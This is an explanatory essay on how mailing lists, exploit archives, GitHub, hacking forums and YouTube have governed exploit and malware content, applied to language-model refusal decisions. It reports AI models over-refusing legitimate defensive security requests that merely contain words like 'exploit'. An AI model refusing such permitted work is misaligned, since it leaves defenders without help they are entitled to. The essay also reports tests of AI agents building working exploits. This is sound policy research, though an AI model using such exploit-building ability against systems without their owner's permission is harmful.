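# What exploit and malware rules on code-hosting platforms imply for how language models answer hacking requests

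## What exploit code is, and how hosting it differs from writing it on request

Exploit code uses a flaw in software to do something a system's owner did not mean to allow, such as reading someone else's mail. Security professionals write it to find and prove weaknesses, and they publish much of it on sites such as GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Intruders use it to break in. Since the 1990s, the people who run mailing lists, databases and code-hosting sites have had to decide which exploit code may stay public. Companies that build language models, the AI systems behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT, now face a similar decision whenever a user asks for an exploit or help testing a network.

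### One flaw, from discovery to attack

Suppose a small vendor sells a mail server, the program that receives and stores an organisation's e-mail, and about ten thousand organisations use it. In March, a researcher who has installed a copy on her own machine finds that she can read a mailbox without its password. The flaw that lets her do this is a vulnerability. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of such flaws since 1988. Its handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, defines a vulnerability more broadly as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, so a careless configuration counts as well as a bug.

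She then writes a short program that opens a test mailbox on her own server and prints the one message in it. The program is an exploit, and it is also a proof of concept (PoC) because its only purpose is to prove that the flaw is real. Security people use the two terms loosely. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models handle security requests, reserves "exploit" for code that reaches an attacker's goal, and notes that public collections of such code follow no consistent usage. CERT/CC calls any software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect an exploit, even if the effect is only a demonstration. A rule that allowed proofs of concept and banned exploits would therefore settle very little until someone defined the two terms.

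No fix exists yet. If the flaw became known that month, or an intruder used it, it would be a zero-day. (CERT/CC avoids the term in its guide, on the ground that it is hard to define.)

The researcher now has to choose whom to tell. Under coordinated disclosure, she reports the flaw to the vendor, which confirms it, writes a patch (an update that removes the flaw) and gives her a release date. She may test the patch before release, and both sides publish their advisories on the agreed day. Under full disclosure, she publishes everything at once, usually with the PoC and sometimes without telling the vendor first. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* explains the reasoning for full disclosure, which is that customers learn how bad the problem is, can press the vendor and can defend themselves, and other researchers can check the finding. She could also publish a warning but withhold the PoC for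 a while to slow down anyone building an attack.

Governments favour coordinated disclosure, but not open-ended secrecy. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with the National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, warns vendors that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the same flaw on their own. The agencies also list a minimised proof of concept among the contents of an ideal report, so to that extent exploit code is a normal part of reporting a flaw to a vendor.

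The researcher coordinates disclosure with the vendor, which releases the patch in June, and a week later she puts her PoC on GitHub. The patch fixes the product, but each organisation's own copy, which CERT/CC calls an instance, stays vulnerable until someone there installs the patch. By July, four thousand organisations still haven't installed it. A criminal group takes the PoC, adds code to search for unpatched servers and copy mail in bulk, and breaks into several hundred servers. On each one, it leaves a program that encrypts the stored mail so that the group can demand a ransom. This program is malware, software written to harm a computer's user or to act against that user's wishes. Some malware contains an exploit, but a program that a victim installs by mistake doesn't need one.

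### Why defenders want the same file

In the same weeks, a hospital hires a firm to do a penetration test, which means attacking its mail server, with written permission, and reporting the weaknesses found. The tester runs the researcher's PoC. Checking the version number would be quicker but less reliable, since a flaw may affect only servers with a particular configuration. Meanwhile, an engineer at a bank runs the PoC against an isolated copy of the server, notes the traces it leaves in the logs, and writes a detection rule, a pattern that monitoring software uses to raise an alarm if those traces appear again.

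A tester, a writer of detection rules and a criminal group have all run the same file. The hospital's permission and the parts the criminals added distinguish these uses, but the shared code does not. Material that serves both attackers and defenders in this way is called dual-use content.

Content can still matter, because one PoC may bring an attacker much closer to a working attack than another. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts score PoC requests on a four-level scale by how much work would remain before a real attack. Level-one code only shows that the flaw exists, while level-four code achieves the unauthorised goal, or would after a trivial substitution. The researcher's small program looks harmless but probably belongs at level four, since an intruder would only have to change the server and mailbox it targets.

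They then asked two AI agents to build working exploits from a program's source code and a description of its flaw, with and without a PoC to start from. On the 27 level-four tasks, the agent using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded 15 times without a PoC and 26 times with one, while the agent using MiMo V2.6 Pro went from 21 to 26. On the 24 level-three tasks, the DeepSeek agent went from 14 to 17 and the MiMo agent from 11 to 18. A nearly finished PoC clearly helps an attacker, but both agents built more than half of the level-four exploits without any PoC, which limits how much anyone can gain by withholding one.

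Sorting requests by content is also harder than it looks from the scale. Pairs of the experts gave a request the same score only 52.5% of the time, and about one time in six they disagreed on whether it was safe or risky.

### Questions a rule can turn on

Anyone who writes a rule for such material has a fairly short list of things to ask about:

1. What is the material?
2. Who wants it?
3. For what purpose?
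4. Against which system?
5. Does a fix exist?
6. Are attacks under way?
7. What is the venue for?

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compares four requests by how much the model would contribute to an attack. Scanning a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing, and scanning it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. If the user also wants an exploit for whatever the scan finds, the model does the main technical work of an attack. If the user also wants it to find targets on the internet and run the exploit against them, the model does nearly all the work. The subject hardly changes from one request to the next, which is why Linder, Segal and colleagues think bans on whole topics work badly.

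The answer to a request can change completely depending on who asks. Verified access means giving users who have proved their identity or profession answers that other users do not get. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber only to security professionals it has vetted. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026), the model completed 95% of the requests in an internal test of advanced attack work. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can apply for access that covers writing detection rules and analysing malware, but penetration testing and exploit development require an approved organisation.

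Purpose seems to be the most important question, and it is the hardest to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may intend to patch them or to break into something. Asking the user does not help much, because the user can easily lie. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for the same actions with different introductions, and all three refused one and carried out the other. They told their own experts to ignore stated intent when grading requests. People who cannot check a purpose often presume one. CERT/CC advises vendors to assume that anyone who takes the trouble to report a flaw means well, and GitHub presumes good intentions in the security research it hosts.

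The target is easier to define. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to discover or exploit vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation, but exempts tests on systems that users own or have permission to test. Under that rule, the hospital's tester may run the exploit and the criminal group may not. But the tester's permission is set out in a contract, and there may be no sign of it in the code or the request.

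Whether a fix exists and whether attacks are under way both change over time. Publishing the mail-server PoC in April would have exposed ten thousand organisations that could not yet patch, but in July it endangers only those that have not patched. CERT/CC treats active attacks as a strong reason to disclose sooner, so that defenders can act, whereas GitHub treats an attack that uses a file it hosts as grounds for restricting that file. I see no contradiction, because warning people about a flaw is different from publishing a working exploit.

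A hosting site's purpose matters because it affects how people use the code there. GitHub also runs npm, a registry from which programmers' tools automatically fetch and install packages, and regards it as a place for installing and running code, not for research. The researcher's PoC can be hosted on a GitHub page, where people read it, but in an npm package it might run on the machine of someone who didn't know it was there.

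### The host's decision and the developer's decision

A host such as GitHub decides whether existing code stays public. Its staff can look at the finished file, the explanation beside it and any complaints. They usually act after publication and rarely know who has downloaded the file or why.

A host can remove a file, require a login to download it, or label it without restricting access. A login requirement keeps the file available to people with an account but stops malware from downloading it anonymously. In the rare cases where GitHub restricts dual-use content, it prefers to require a login and removes content only as a last resort. GitHub also recommends, but does not require, that authors describe potentially harmful content in a notice and name a contact for abuse complaints. Authors who think a restriction is mistaken can appeal within six months, and GitHub promises that a human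 will decide the appeal.

A model developer decides whether a system will write new code, or take actions, for one user in private. When the hospital's tester asks a model for a program that checks the mail server, there is no existing file to inspect, and no outsider will see the answer. The developer has to decide largely in advance, by shaping how the model and the software around it respond to requests. The line between requests a model answers and requests it declines is called its refusal boundary. A request also counts as declined if a filter outside the model blocks the answer.

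Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the developer's usual tools. Training teaches the model to decline some requests. Filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, are separate models that check a conversation as it happens and can trigger extra instructions to steer the answer, or stop it altogether. Monitoring summarizes many conversations and looks for patterns across an account, to catch what a filter may miss, such as a user who splits an attack into small requests that each look innocent. Accounts that break the rules may get a warning or a ban.

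Banned users can appeal too. According to Anthropic's *Platform Security*, the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans. Those figures cover all kinds of misuse, not just hacking. A refused request is less serious than a ban, and Anthropic's policy states that being blocked does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

Such blocks do affect legitimate users. A refusal is wrongful if the request was legitimate and the developer's own policy allows it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned network-defense competition and found that models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests with the same meaning and none of those words. Models that react to such words will tend to wrongly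 refuse the bank's engineer, who can hardly describe the job without them.

A model that can use tools and run programs, known as an agent, could also test the hospital's server itself instead of only writing the code. Linder and colleagues concede that a request for code and a request to carry out the attack may get the same grades on their five measures, and suggest that some organisations may want to permit one and forbid the other. A platform hosting a file has no equivalent choice to make.

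There is a case for using the rules that hosts worked out for existing code as a guide for systems that produce code, or attack a machine, on request. In both cases the same people want the same material, and hosts have argued in public for years about how to serve testers without helping intruders. But one reason to tolerate a public exploit is that the bank's engineer can study the same file that the criminals use. A model's private answer gives the engineer nothing to study, and it may include the search for unpatched servers and the bulk copying of mail that the researcher left out of her PoC. However, a developer can find out who is asking before the model answers, which a host with an open download page cannot do.

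## Mailing lists and exploit databases, 1993 to 2020

Long before GitHub existed, people published exploits on mailing lists and in archives that volunteers and small companies ran. The editors decided, mostly one submission at a time, what the public could read and download. Their decisions made it normal for a researcher like the one with the mail-server flaw to publish her code.

### The mailing lists

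Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, an e-mail list about security flaws, in November 1993 because he was unhappy with the official channels, particularly CERT/CC. Elias Levy, who later ran the list under the name Aleph One, recalled that vendors weren't making patches at the time, so subscribers worked out how to fix the software themselves. Bugtraq had 2,500 subscribers in May 1995 and more than 40,000 by February 2000.

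At first anyone could post to Bugtraq. Moderation began in June 1995, and Levy moderated the list from 1996 to 2001. In *Usage guidelines for BUGTRAQ*, Aleph One (1996) asked for detailed discussion of security holes in Unix, the family of operating systems behind much of the early internet, including how to exploit and fix them. He welcomed exploit programs but said in the same message that the list was "not intended to be about cracking systems". He gave no test for telling acceptable exploit code from cracking material, and did not ask posters or readers what they wanted the code for. He threatened to stop only one-liners and other messages without substance.

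Levy even rejected a post in December 2000 because it gave his readers too little detail. The security company @stake had sent in a short notice about a hole in AOL's instant-messaging program, with a link to the full advisory on its own website. Levy asked subscribers what they thought, and Greene (2000), in *BugTraq, @Stake differ on vulnerability reports*, reported that more than five hundred had answered. Levy estimated that about 95% of them agreed with him.

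Len Rose and John Cartwright started the Full Disclosure list in July 2002, and it drew people who thought Bugtraq had changed for the worse. A month later, the antivirus company Symantec bought SecurityFocus, which owned Bugtraq. Cartwright's *Full-Disclosure Mailing List Charter* allowed members to post any information about vulnerabilities, including exploit code. It banned gratuitous advertising, and Cartwright asked members to avoid politics "at all costs". Attachments could not be active, as a worm would be, or malicious to the recipient. This rule protected subscribers who opened an attachment, but not people whose systems a subscriber might attack with it.

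In *The Full-Disclosure FAQ*, Cartwright (2013) believed in "all or nothing", meaning that anyone who discloses a flaw publicly should supply all the necessary details, though he did not think it was good to disclose every flaw. He ran the Full Disclosure mailing list without moderation until 2010, then began to screen new subscribers, mainly to catch defamatory posts that could get him into legal trouble. He closed the list in March 2014 after a security researcher demanded large-scale deletions and threatened legal action.

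Fyodor, who wrote the network scanner Nmap, opened a successor the same month. According to SecWiki's *FD Moderation*, its moderators mainly consider whether a message has enough useful security information to justify mailing it to 11,000 people. They reject most opinions and jokes, and they want the source code of any new tool, which makes it harder to hide something malicious. If a vendor ignores a researcher's reports, they recommend sending the full details to the list. They generally don't check whether a posted exploit works, and they warn on Full Disclosure's sign-up page, *Fulldisclosure*, that running one can be disastrous.

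One list, oss-security, which covered flaws in open-source software, did have a guideline against working attack code. While members were drafting the list's charter, Bressers (2008) explained in *Re: charter* that he wanted test cases that trigger a flaw, not tools that someone could use maliciously. "We don't need the heat," he wrote. The guideline survived, but by 2014 Solar Designer, a leading figure on the list, had admitted to always being tempted to remove it. Cherepanov (2014), in *Re: list policy*, encouraged him to do so, calling it strange beside the other guidelines, which were technical or meant to reduce noise.

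### The archives

Old exploits are hard to find on a mailing list, so people began building archives. Ken Williams launched one, Packet Storm, in 1998. Its host, Harvard University, took it offline in 1999 after a single e-mail from the founder of another site, AntiOnline. The e-mail complained about allegedly libellous material, not exploits, according to Cult_Hero and Space Rogue in *Net Thug Shuts Down Largest Free Security Site* (1999). Williams sold the site to the Kroll-O'Gara Company that year, and it returned to community hands a little over a year later.

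Packet Storm now holds more than 50,000 exploits, and its editors decide what goes in. Packet Storm's *About* lists what they usually refuse: crime kits, software that exists only to damage a system, and flaws in a one-off service that affect only its owner. It illustrates the last exclusion with a hypothetical flaw in a social network's home-made cafeteria menu. Publishing that flaw would do the public no good, whereas 10,000 companies using the same web-publishing program would all need to hear about a flaw in it. The editors make exceptions, for instance when a service's owner ignores a report and leaves users exposed.

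Their other rules are meant to keep the archive useful. Packet Storm's *Submission Process* requires the affected version numbers in nearly every case, so that an entry stays accurate after the vendor releases a patch. The editors reject duplicates, merge thirty similar findings into one entry, and refuse sales pitches and personal data from breaches. They rarely post a program without its source code, so that readers can inspect a tool before running it.

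A hacker called str0ke started milw0rm in early 2004, after FrSIRT, an earlier public source of exploits, had become a paid service. According to Exploit Database's *History*, milw0rm earned trust because str0ke verified every exploit before adding it. He could not keep up with this work alone. In July 2009 he posted a farewell, reproduced in *Milw0rm offline* (Sachs, 2009), in which he wrote that submissions were waiting up to 72 hours and that he thought this was unfair to the people who submitted them. He came back within a day or so because he could not leave the e-mails unread. In November he handed the archive to OffSec, a company that trains penetration testers, and OffSec relaunched it as Exploit-DB.

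Exploit Database's current rules are in its *Submissions Guidelines*. OffSec's staff verify, test and catalogue submissions, and run exploits in a lab "when possible", a weaker promise than str0ke's. Every submission except research papers and shellcode (small fragments of machine code that exploits deliver) must contain an exploit or PoC. It must be original, and translating someone else's exploit into another programming language doesn't count. The author must give the version of the affected program and should also name the system used for testing, link to the vendor and supply the flaw's CVE identifier (its number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) if it has one.

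OffSec refuses anything that targets a live website. It also refuses six kinds of flaw:

- reflected cross-site scripting, in which a crafted link makes a website run an attacker's script in a visitor's browser, unless the flaw has a CVE identifier
- clickjacking, which tricks a user into clicking something hidden, again unless it has a CVE identifier
- open redirects, which send visitors from a trusted site to another address
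- path disclosure, which reveals where files sit on a server
- DLL hijacking, which makes a Windows program load an attacker's file
- any flaw that an attacker can use only with administrator rights

OffSec gives no reasons, but the list looks like an attempt to shorten a long queue. A rule meant to keep dangerous code from attackers would first exclude exploits for flaws that let a stranger take over a machine, and OffSec accepts those. OffSec's *Offensive Security Exploit Archive Online* (2009) records that the company opened the archive with new exploits of its own for Novell and Hewlett-Packard products.

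The guidelines let an author submit an exploit for an unpatched flaw without showing that the vendor knows about it. As of June 2026 they had no rule on AI-written submissions, although the originality requirement would exclude a model's translation of an existing exploit. Exploit Database's *Terms of Service* forbid active malware and any use of the site to deliver exploits to victims, for example as part of a system for controlling infected machines. OffSec can remove content at its sole discretion, and the terms provide no appeal.

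### Metasploit

Metasploit is a toolkit rather than an archive, and packages exploits as modules that a tester can select, aim at a system and run. HD Moore wrote the first version in 2003 while working on a penetration-testing team that depended on public exploits. *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010) describes most of that public code as useless for professional work, because it contained memory addresses that fitted only one system and lacked the information needed to adapt it. Version 1.0 had 11 exploits. Version 2.0, released in April 2004, had 19, all of which the developers had rewritten from scratch. When outsiders began to contribute, the core team quietly rewrote most newcomers' first two or three modules but left the credit with the contributor.

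Rapid7, a security company, bought Metasploit in October 2009, but the core developers still decide what it includes. Under Metasploit's *Acceptance Guidelines*, an exploit should end in a shell, which is a command line on the target machine, and should work with little configuration. Authors should list only the systems they have tested it on. Metasploit's developers therefore require what oss-security's guideline discouraged, which is level-four code on the four-level scale that Saebo and colleagues used. They tell beginners to start by turning a PoC from Exploit-DB into a module.

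The developers also keep mass automation out of the core toolkit. The reason given in the guidelines is that earlier attempts, such as a component called db_autopwn, rarely did what users expected and became very hard to configure. The same rule could also have come from concern about misuse, since a criminal group would like a tool that attacks many machines unattended.

Metasploit modules may use flaws that are unpatched and undisclosed. Rapid7's *Cooperative Disclosure* (2013) offers to help the finder of such a flaw build a module and advises against submitting it publicly, as is usual. When its own staff find a flaw, Rapid7 releases the exploit 90 days after contacting the vendor. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw, Metasploit's guide for contributors lets the team take over an unfinished module to publish it sooner. GitHub, by contrast, may restrict a file that attackers are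 using.

AI-written modules are welcome on the same terms as any others. By November 2026 contributors had to state whether they had used AI tools and, if so, which ones and how. They also had to show the module working against a controlled test system. The maintainers had received several AI submissions that "looked really neat, and did nothing" they were supposed to do. Rapid7 had similar quality problems on AttackerKB, its separate site for vulnerability assessments. It ended community contributions there in 2026, partly because people had hastily generated inaccurate entries with AI.

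### The vendors' objection

Vendors had a serious objection to researchers publishing exploit instructions, and Scott Culp made it in October 2001. He managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products. He estimated that worms, programs that spread by themselves between machines, had caused billions of dollars in damage over the previous year. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) blamed the people who wrote the worms, but also the researchers who had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaws. All five worms he named, including Code Red and Nimda, used flaws for which such instructions were public. Some used the same file names and exploit code as the published instructions.

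That is good evidence of copying, but weaker evidence that the worms would not have appeared otherwise. Culp conceded that some people were clever enough to write worms alone. He claimed that publication let novices do it too, and that researchers could "at least raise the bar".

He also disputed the usual defences of publication. He argued that administrators need a patch to protect themselves, not the details, just as someone with a headache can take an aspirin without knowing what causes headaches. He rejected the claim that exploits frighten people into patching, pointing out that fixes had been available for up to a year before the worms struck and few people had installed them. He also warned that vendors would stop being open about flaws if openness always led to attacks.

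Culp's aspirin comparison works only when a patch exists. Without one, a company may have to block some traffic or switch off a feature, and the editor of Packet Storm argues that it may need the exploit to work out which. Culp's argument also doesn't address the needs of people like the bank's engineer, who writes detection rules. His point about unused patches is stronger, though it leaves out anyone who installed a patch because an exploit was published.

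The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001) reported that large companies and security vendors liked Culp's essay and nearly everyone else panned it. In *Answer to Microsoft's Culp 'information anarchy' comments*, Smith quoted Levy, who thought Culp would be more comfortable with an "information dictatorship".

Defenders of full disclosure believed that vendors sat on private reports and that attackers often had the exploit already. Packet Storm's editor recalls an example of the latter from more than twenty years ago. A well-known researcher published a warning about a popular program for storing source code but left out the exploit, for fear of causing the internet's next big problem. Within an hour of Packet Storm posting the warning, someone e-mailed in two working exploits for the same flaw, with a note boasting of years of use. The e-mail came from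 the software maker's own servers. One editor's recollection of one flaw cannot show how often this happens. The editor also argues that the flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model should have been made public at once because attackers were already using many of them, but offers no evidence that they were.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether it matters how many people have an exploit. Culp thought it mattered a great deal, because most would-be attackers cannot write one themselves. Packet Storm's editor thinks a single attacker with automated tools can break into tens of thousands of machines, so the number of people hardly matters. Neither had measurements to test these claims, which only became available later.

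### What coordinated disclosure settled

The camps were closer in practice than their rhetoric suggests. In *Administrivia*, Aleph One (1999) advised researchers to contact the vendor first and allow a week or two for a reply. If the vendor answered, researchers should allow whatever time seemed appropriate for a fix, and extend it in good faith if asked. Two years later, Culp called the same opening steps common sense.

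But Levy's version included a threat to vendors, because a researcher whose vendor stayed silent or kept missing the deadline was supposed to post to the list. Researchers could skip the vendor if they could find nobody to contact, if the vendor no longer supported the product, or if they believed that attackers were already exploiting the flaw and that waiting would do more harm. He also said he would rather see people post without telling the vendor than keep a flaw to themselves. Bugtraq did not enforce any delay either. Blue Boar (2002) pointed out in *Re: Announcing new security mailing list* that the moderator held nothing back and the poster chose when to publish.

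By 2020 most of the field accepted that researchers should normally tell the vendor first and give it a limited time to respond. Packet Storm's editor still rejects this practice and calls it "horribly irresponsible". Waiting periods varied by house policy. Levy allowed a week or two for a first reply, while Rapid7 allowed 90 days for the whole process. The compromise also left open whether to publish the exploit once the wait was over. Culp wanted the public to learn only which products had the flaw, how much damage it could do and how to stay safe, whereas Rapid7 releases an exploit at the end of its 90 days. Coordinated disclosure is mainly an agreement about timing, and the researcher with the mail-server flaw kept to it when she published her PoC.

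### Homakov and the live site

Meanwhile, exploit authors were leaving the archives. VulnCheck, a company that collects exploits, found that Exploit-DB and a similar site, 0day.today, peaked around 2010. It also found that nearly all the exploits missing from them since then were on GitHub and similar platforms. An author with a GitHub account could publish without waiting for an editor. By 2025, VulnCheck's team was reviewing roughly 20,000 exploits a year from these platforms, according to the company's *Death by 20k PoCs* (2026).

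GitHub's first well-known dispute over a security researcher came in 2012 and concerned an attack on its own site rather than code it hosted. Egor Homakov had complained publicly about mass assignment, a weakness common in websites built with Ruby on Rails, a programming framework that GitHub used. Mass assignment lets a visitor change fields that a form was never meant to expose. The day after his complaint, Homakov privately reported a flaw in GitHub, and the company worked with him to fix it. Two days later he found another in the form for updating public keys, which identify users when they upload code. He exploited it on the live site without telling GitHub first.

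According to GitHub's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the company suspended Homakov under its terms of service while it investigated, then reinstated him after finding no malicious intent. It also apologised for having been unclear about how to report flaws and added a section on the subject to its security policy.

GitHub had not punished Homakov for discussing the weakness in public, and it had fixed the flaw he reported privately. It acted when he used a flaw on a system that belonged to someone else. GitHub blurred this distinction a little by faulting him for acting "without responsible disclosure", as though the only problem were a lack of notice. Publishing a flaw and using it to break into someone's server are separate acts, and a person can do either without the other.

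The older venues had drawn a similar line for different reasons. In *Administrivia*, Ahmad (2002) told Bugtraq's readers that he had rejected the few reports he had received about holes in specific websites. He had approved some posts about cross-site scripting in websites when he saw a risk to users, but wasn't comfortable doing so. He reasoned that a website flaw no longer exists anywhere once the owner fixes it, so publishing it is less useful than publishing a flaw in software that thousands of people run. Before the fix, the details would let intruders in. But silence would leave the site's users at risk, and if he allowed vague warnings instead, anyone could allege anything. Steve (2002), a moderator writing as Blue Boar in the same thread, also had a policy against posts about holes that only one site could fix, and was often torn about applying it.

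Exploit-DB's ban on live targets and Packet Storm's cafeteria menu rest on the same reasoning. Metasploit's guidelines apply it to Facebook, which they describe as having exactly one deployed instance. Under those guidelines, a module that exposes a private Facebook profile is unwelcome, but one that takes over a popular web-publishing program is welcome. The distinction is also practical, because an editor can test a mail server exploit on their own copy of the server but can test an exploit for someone's website only by attacking the site.

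### What the editors judged

Editors at all these venues spent most of their effort on accuracy and form. They checked whether the exploit worked, which versions it affected, whether someone had already sent it in, and whether the post had enough detail to be worth reading. An editor can answer these questions with the file and a test machine. The main exceptions were Bressers's rule against working exploits, Packet Storm's refusal of crime kits, and the widespread reluctance to publish holes in a single website, and each concerned the material or its target.

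None of these editors tried to find out what a reader meant to do with the code. Packet Storm's editors tell visitors that the exploits are free to download "for whatever operation you have planned".

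## What hacking forums and video sites banned, 2016 to 2021

Packet Storm's editors offered only files, so they could ignore what readers planned to do with them. On Hack Forums, a large English-language site for people interested in hacking, members also sold attacks to one another. The site's owner stopped part of that trade in 2016. Over the next five years, YouTube penalised a channel for its hacking lessons, and three forums banned advertising for ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. These rules have little to do with exploit code, but the people who wrote them also had to distinguish testing and teaching from attacks.

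### Paid attacks on Hack Forums

A denial-of-service attack sends a website or home connection so much traffic that nobody can use it. By 2016, anyone could rent such attacks from services called booters or stressers, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers were gamers who wanted to knock an opponent offline. Hack Forums had a section for these services called Server Stress Testing. According to Computerworld, its stated purpose was to let members offer to test how well a website would handle heavy traffic.

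In September 2016, someone attacked the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who had exposed several booter operators. The attacker used Mirai, malware that takes over poorly secured cameras and video recorders. At the end of the month, a member of Hack Forums published Mirai's source code there. On 21 October, another Mirai attack hit Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, and caused outages at Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix. Five days later, Jesse LaBrocca, the owner of Hack Forums, told members he expected a backlash. On 28 October, he permanently closed the booter section and banned the sale and advertising of booters.

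In the announcement, quoted in Krebs on Security's *Hackforums Shutters Booter Service Bazaar* (2016), LaBrocca wrote, "I loathe having to censor material that could be beneficial to members," but added that he had to make sure the forum continued to exist. Hackread's *HackForums delete "Server Stress Testing" amidst links with Dyn DDoS Attack* quoted him disputing the forum's connection with Mirai, saying that the member who posted the code had joined only three months earlier. He didn't mention pressure from law enforcement, but *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) traced the immediate cause of the closure to a telephone conversation between him and an FBI agent.

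The ban cost LaBrocca money, since dozens of booters advertised on the forum and a prominent spot cost up to $60 a week. It was also narrow, and members went on advertising botnets (networks of hijacked machines), malware for controlling other people's computers, and access to the hacked computers of teenage girls. Allison Nixon of the security company Flashpoint told Krebs that closing the booter section seemed almost arbitrary given what else was on the forum. Fear of the police explains the choice better than any judgement about which products did the most harm. Still, the rule was easy to apply, because a moderator can recognise an advertisement for paid attacks without reading code or guessing how a reader would use it.

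### Did closing the section reduce attacks?

Collier and colleagues tried to measure the effect. Their main data came from decoy computers that booters unwittingly used in one common type of attack, which let the researchers count the victims. They modelled the logarithm of the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for a rising trend, the time of year and Easter, because attacks increase in school holidays. Where the count fell well below the model's prediction, they added a term for the drop, then compared the drops with known events.

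Five drops in attacks were statistically significant. The one that began when LaBrocca closed the section had a coefficient of −0.360, which means attacks were about 30% below the expected level (e^−0.36 ≈ 0.70). Collier and colleagues matched the other four to actions by courts and police.

| Event | Who acted | Attacks compared with the expected level | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | Forum owner | −30% | 13 weeks |
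| Sentencing in the case of vDOS, a large booter, December 2017 | British court | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser, another large booter, April 2018 | Police in several countries | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Mirai sentencing and other actions, October 2018 | Mainly US courts | −40% | 8 weeks |
| Seizure of 15 booter domains and three arrests, December 2018 | FBI | −32% | 10 weeks |

Part of the 30% in the forum's row may be due to police action. Between 5 and 9 December 2016, well within the 13 weeks, police in more than a dozen countries arrested 34 people in an operation against booter users, and the model has no separate term for that operation. The researchers' other source, the attack totals that booters display on their own sites, can't separate the two effects because the researchers only began collecting those totals in November 2017.

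The national figures also make it a little harder to attribute the falls in attacks to the forum's closure. Attacks on victims in Britain fell by 48% for 15 weeks and those on victims in the United States by 30% for seven weeks, while those on victims in Poland did not change significantly. The largest fall, 52%, was in France. Yet Collier and colleagues suggest that some later police actions had little effect there because French customers had their own French-language booters. If so, the closure of an English-language forum should have had little effect there too. The researchers warn that unknown causes may explain some of the drops.

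It is still plausible that the closure caused much of the drop in attacks. Customers had lost a place where they could find and compare booters, and where other members treated paying for an attack as normal. Collier and colleagues think many customers believed that booting was harmless and effectively legal, and an openly advertised section named after testing must have reinforced that belief. British police had some success against the same belief. From December 2017 to June 2018, they bought search advertisements warning young people that such attacks were illegal, and attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets kept rising.

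Some of the trade moved to a replacement forum, which had almost 800 members when it closed in April 2018. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how sellers also dispersed to their own channels on the messaging services Discord and Telegram, with no central meeting place. Police had trouble removing booters once they were scattered. After the FBI seized 49 booter domains in December 2022, more than half of the sites came back, typically within a day, although their new addresses drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors. The worldwide number of attacks fell by 20% to 40% and recovered within about six weeks. The two studies measure attacks differently, but neither found a takedown whose effect lasted as long as that of the forum's ban, which was 13 weeks.

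### Hacking lessons on YouTube

YouTube's rule covered teaching. In 2019, its list of harmful or dangerous content included "instructional hacking and phishing", with the explanation that users must not show others "how to bypass secure computer systems or steal user credentials and personal data". (Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or other private information.)

9to5Google's *YouTube no longer allows 'instructional hacking and phishing' videos* (2019) reported that YouTube added the wording on 2 July. But The Verge's *YouTube's 'instructional hacking' ban threatens computer security teachers* (2019) found the wording in an archived copy from 5 April. YouTube told The Verge that it had only added an example to clarify existing rules.

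Most people heard of the rule through Kody Kinzie, who taught computer security to beginners on a channel called Null Byte. He couldn't upload a video he had made for the Fourth of July about launching fireworks over Wi-Fi, because YouTube had removed some of his earlier videos and given the channel a strike, which blocked new uploads for a week. Security researchers protested, and on 3 July YouTube restored the videos, including the one that had led to the strike. A spokesperson said that YouTube sometimes makes "the wrong call."

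YouTube kept the rule, however. It already had an exception for videos whose main purpose was educational, documentary, scientific or artistic, and Kinzie's seemed to qualify easily. The Verge pointed out that the exception allowed teaching even though the rule banned teaching people about hacking. YouTube gave instructors no further guidance on how to comply.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who helped to stop the WannaCry ransomware attack and writes as MalwareTech, objected to the ban itself. In *YouTube's Policy on Hacking Tutorials is Problematic* (2019), he argued that everyone knows a burglar can climb through an open window, but very few people could recognise someone breaking into a website, and they can't stop what they don't understand. His argument closely resembles the older case for full disclosure, applied to lessons for beginners.

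By August 2026, YouTube's *Harmful or dangerous content policy* no longer mentioned bypassing secure systems. It banned demonstrations of how to use computers "with the intent to steal credentials, compromise personal data, or cause serious harm", and a separate rule covered phishing. The exception for education remained. A first violation usually led to a warning without a penalty.

If the researcher who found the mail-server flaw had filmed herself opening the test mailbox on her own machine, the 2019 wording would have prohibited the video unless the exception applied. The newer wording prohibits it only if she meant to help someone steal or do harm. That is a better rule for her, but a criminal could publish the same video, and a reviewer would have to judge intent from what the speaker said and showed.

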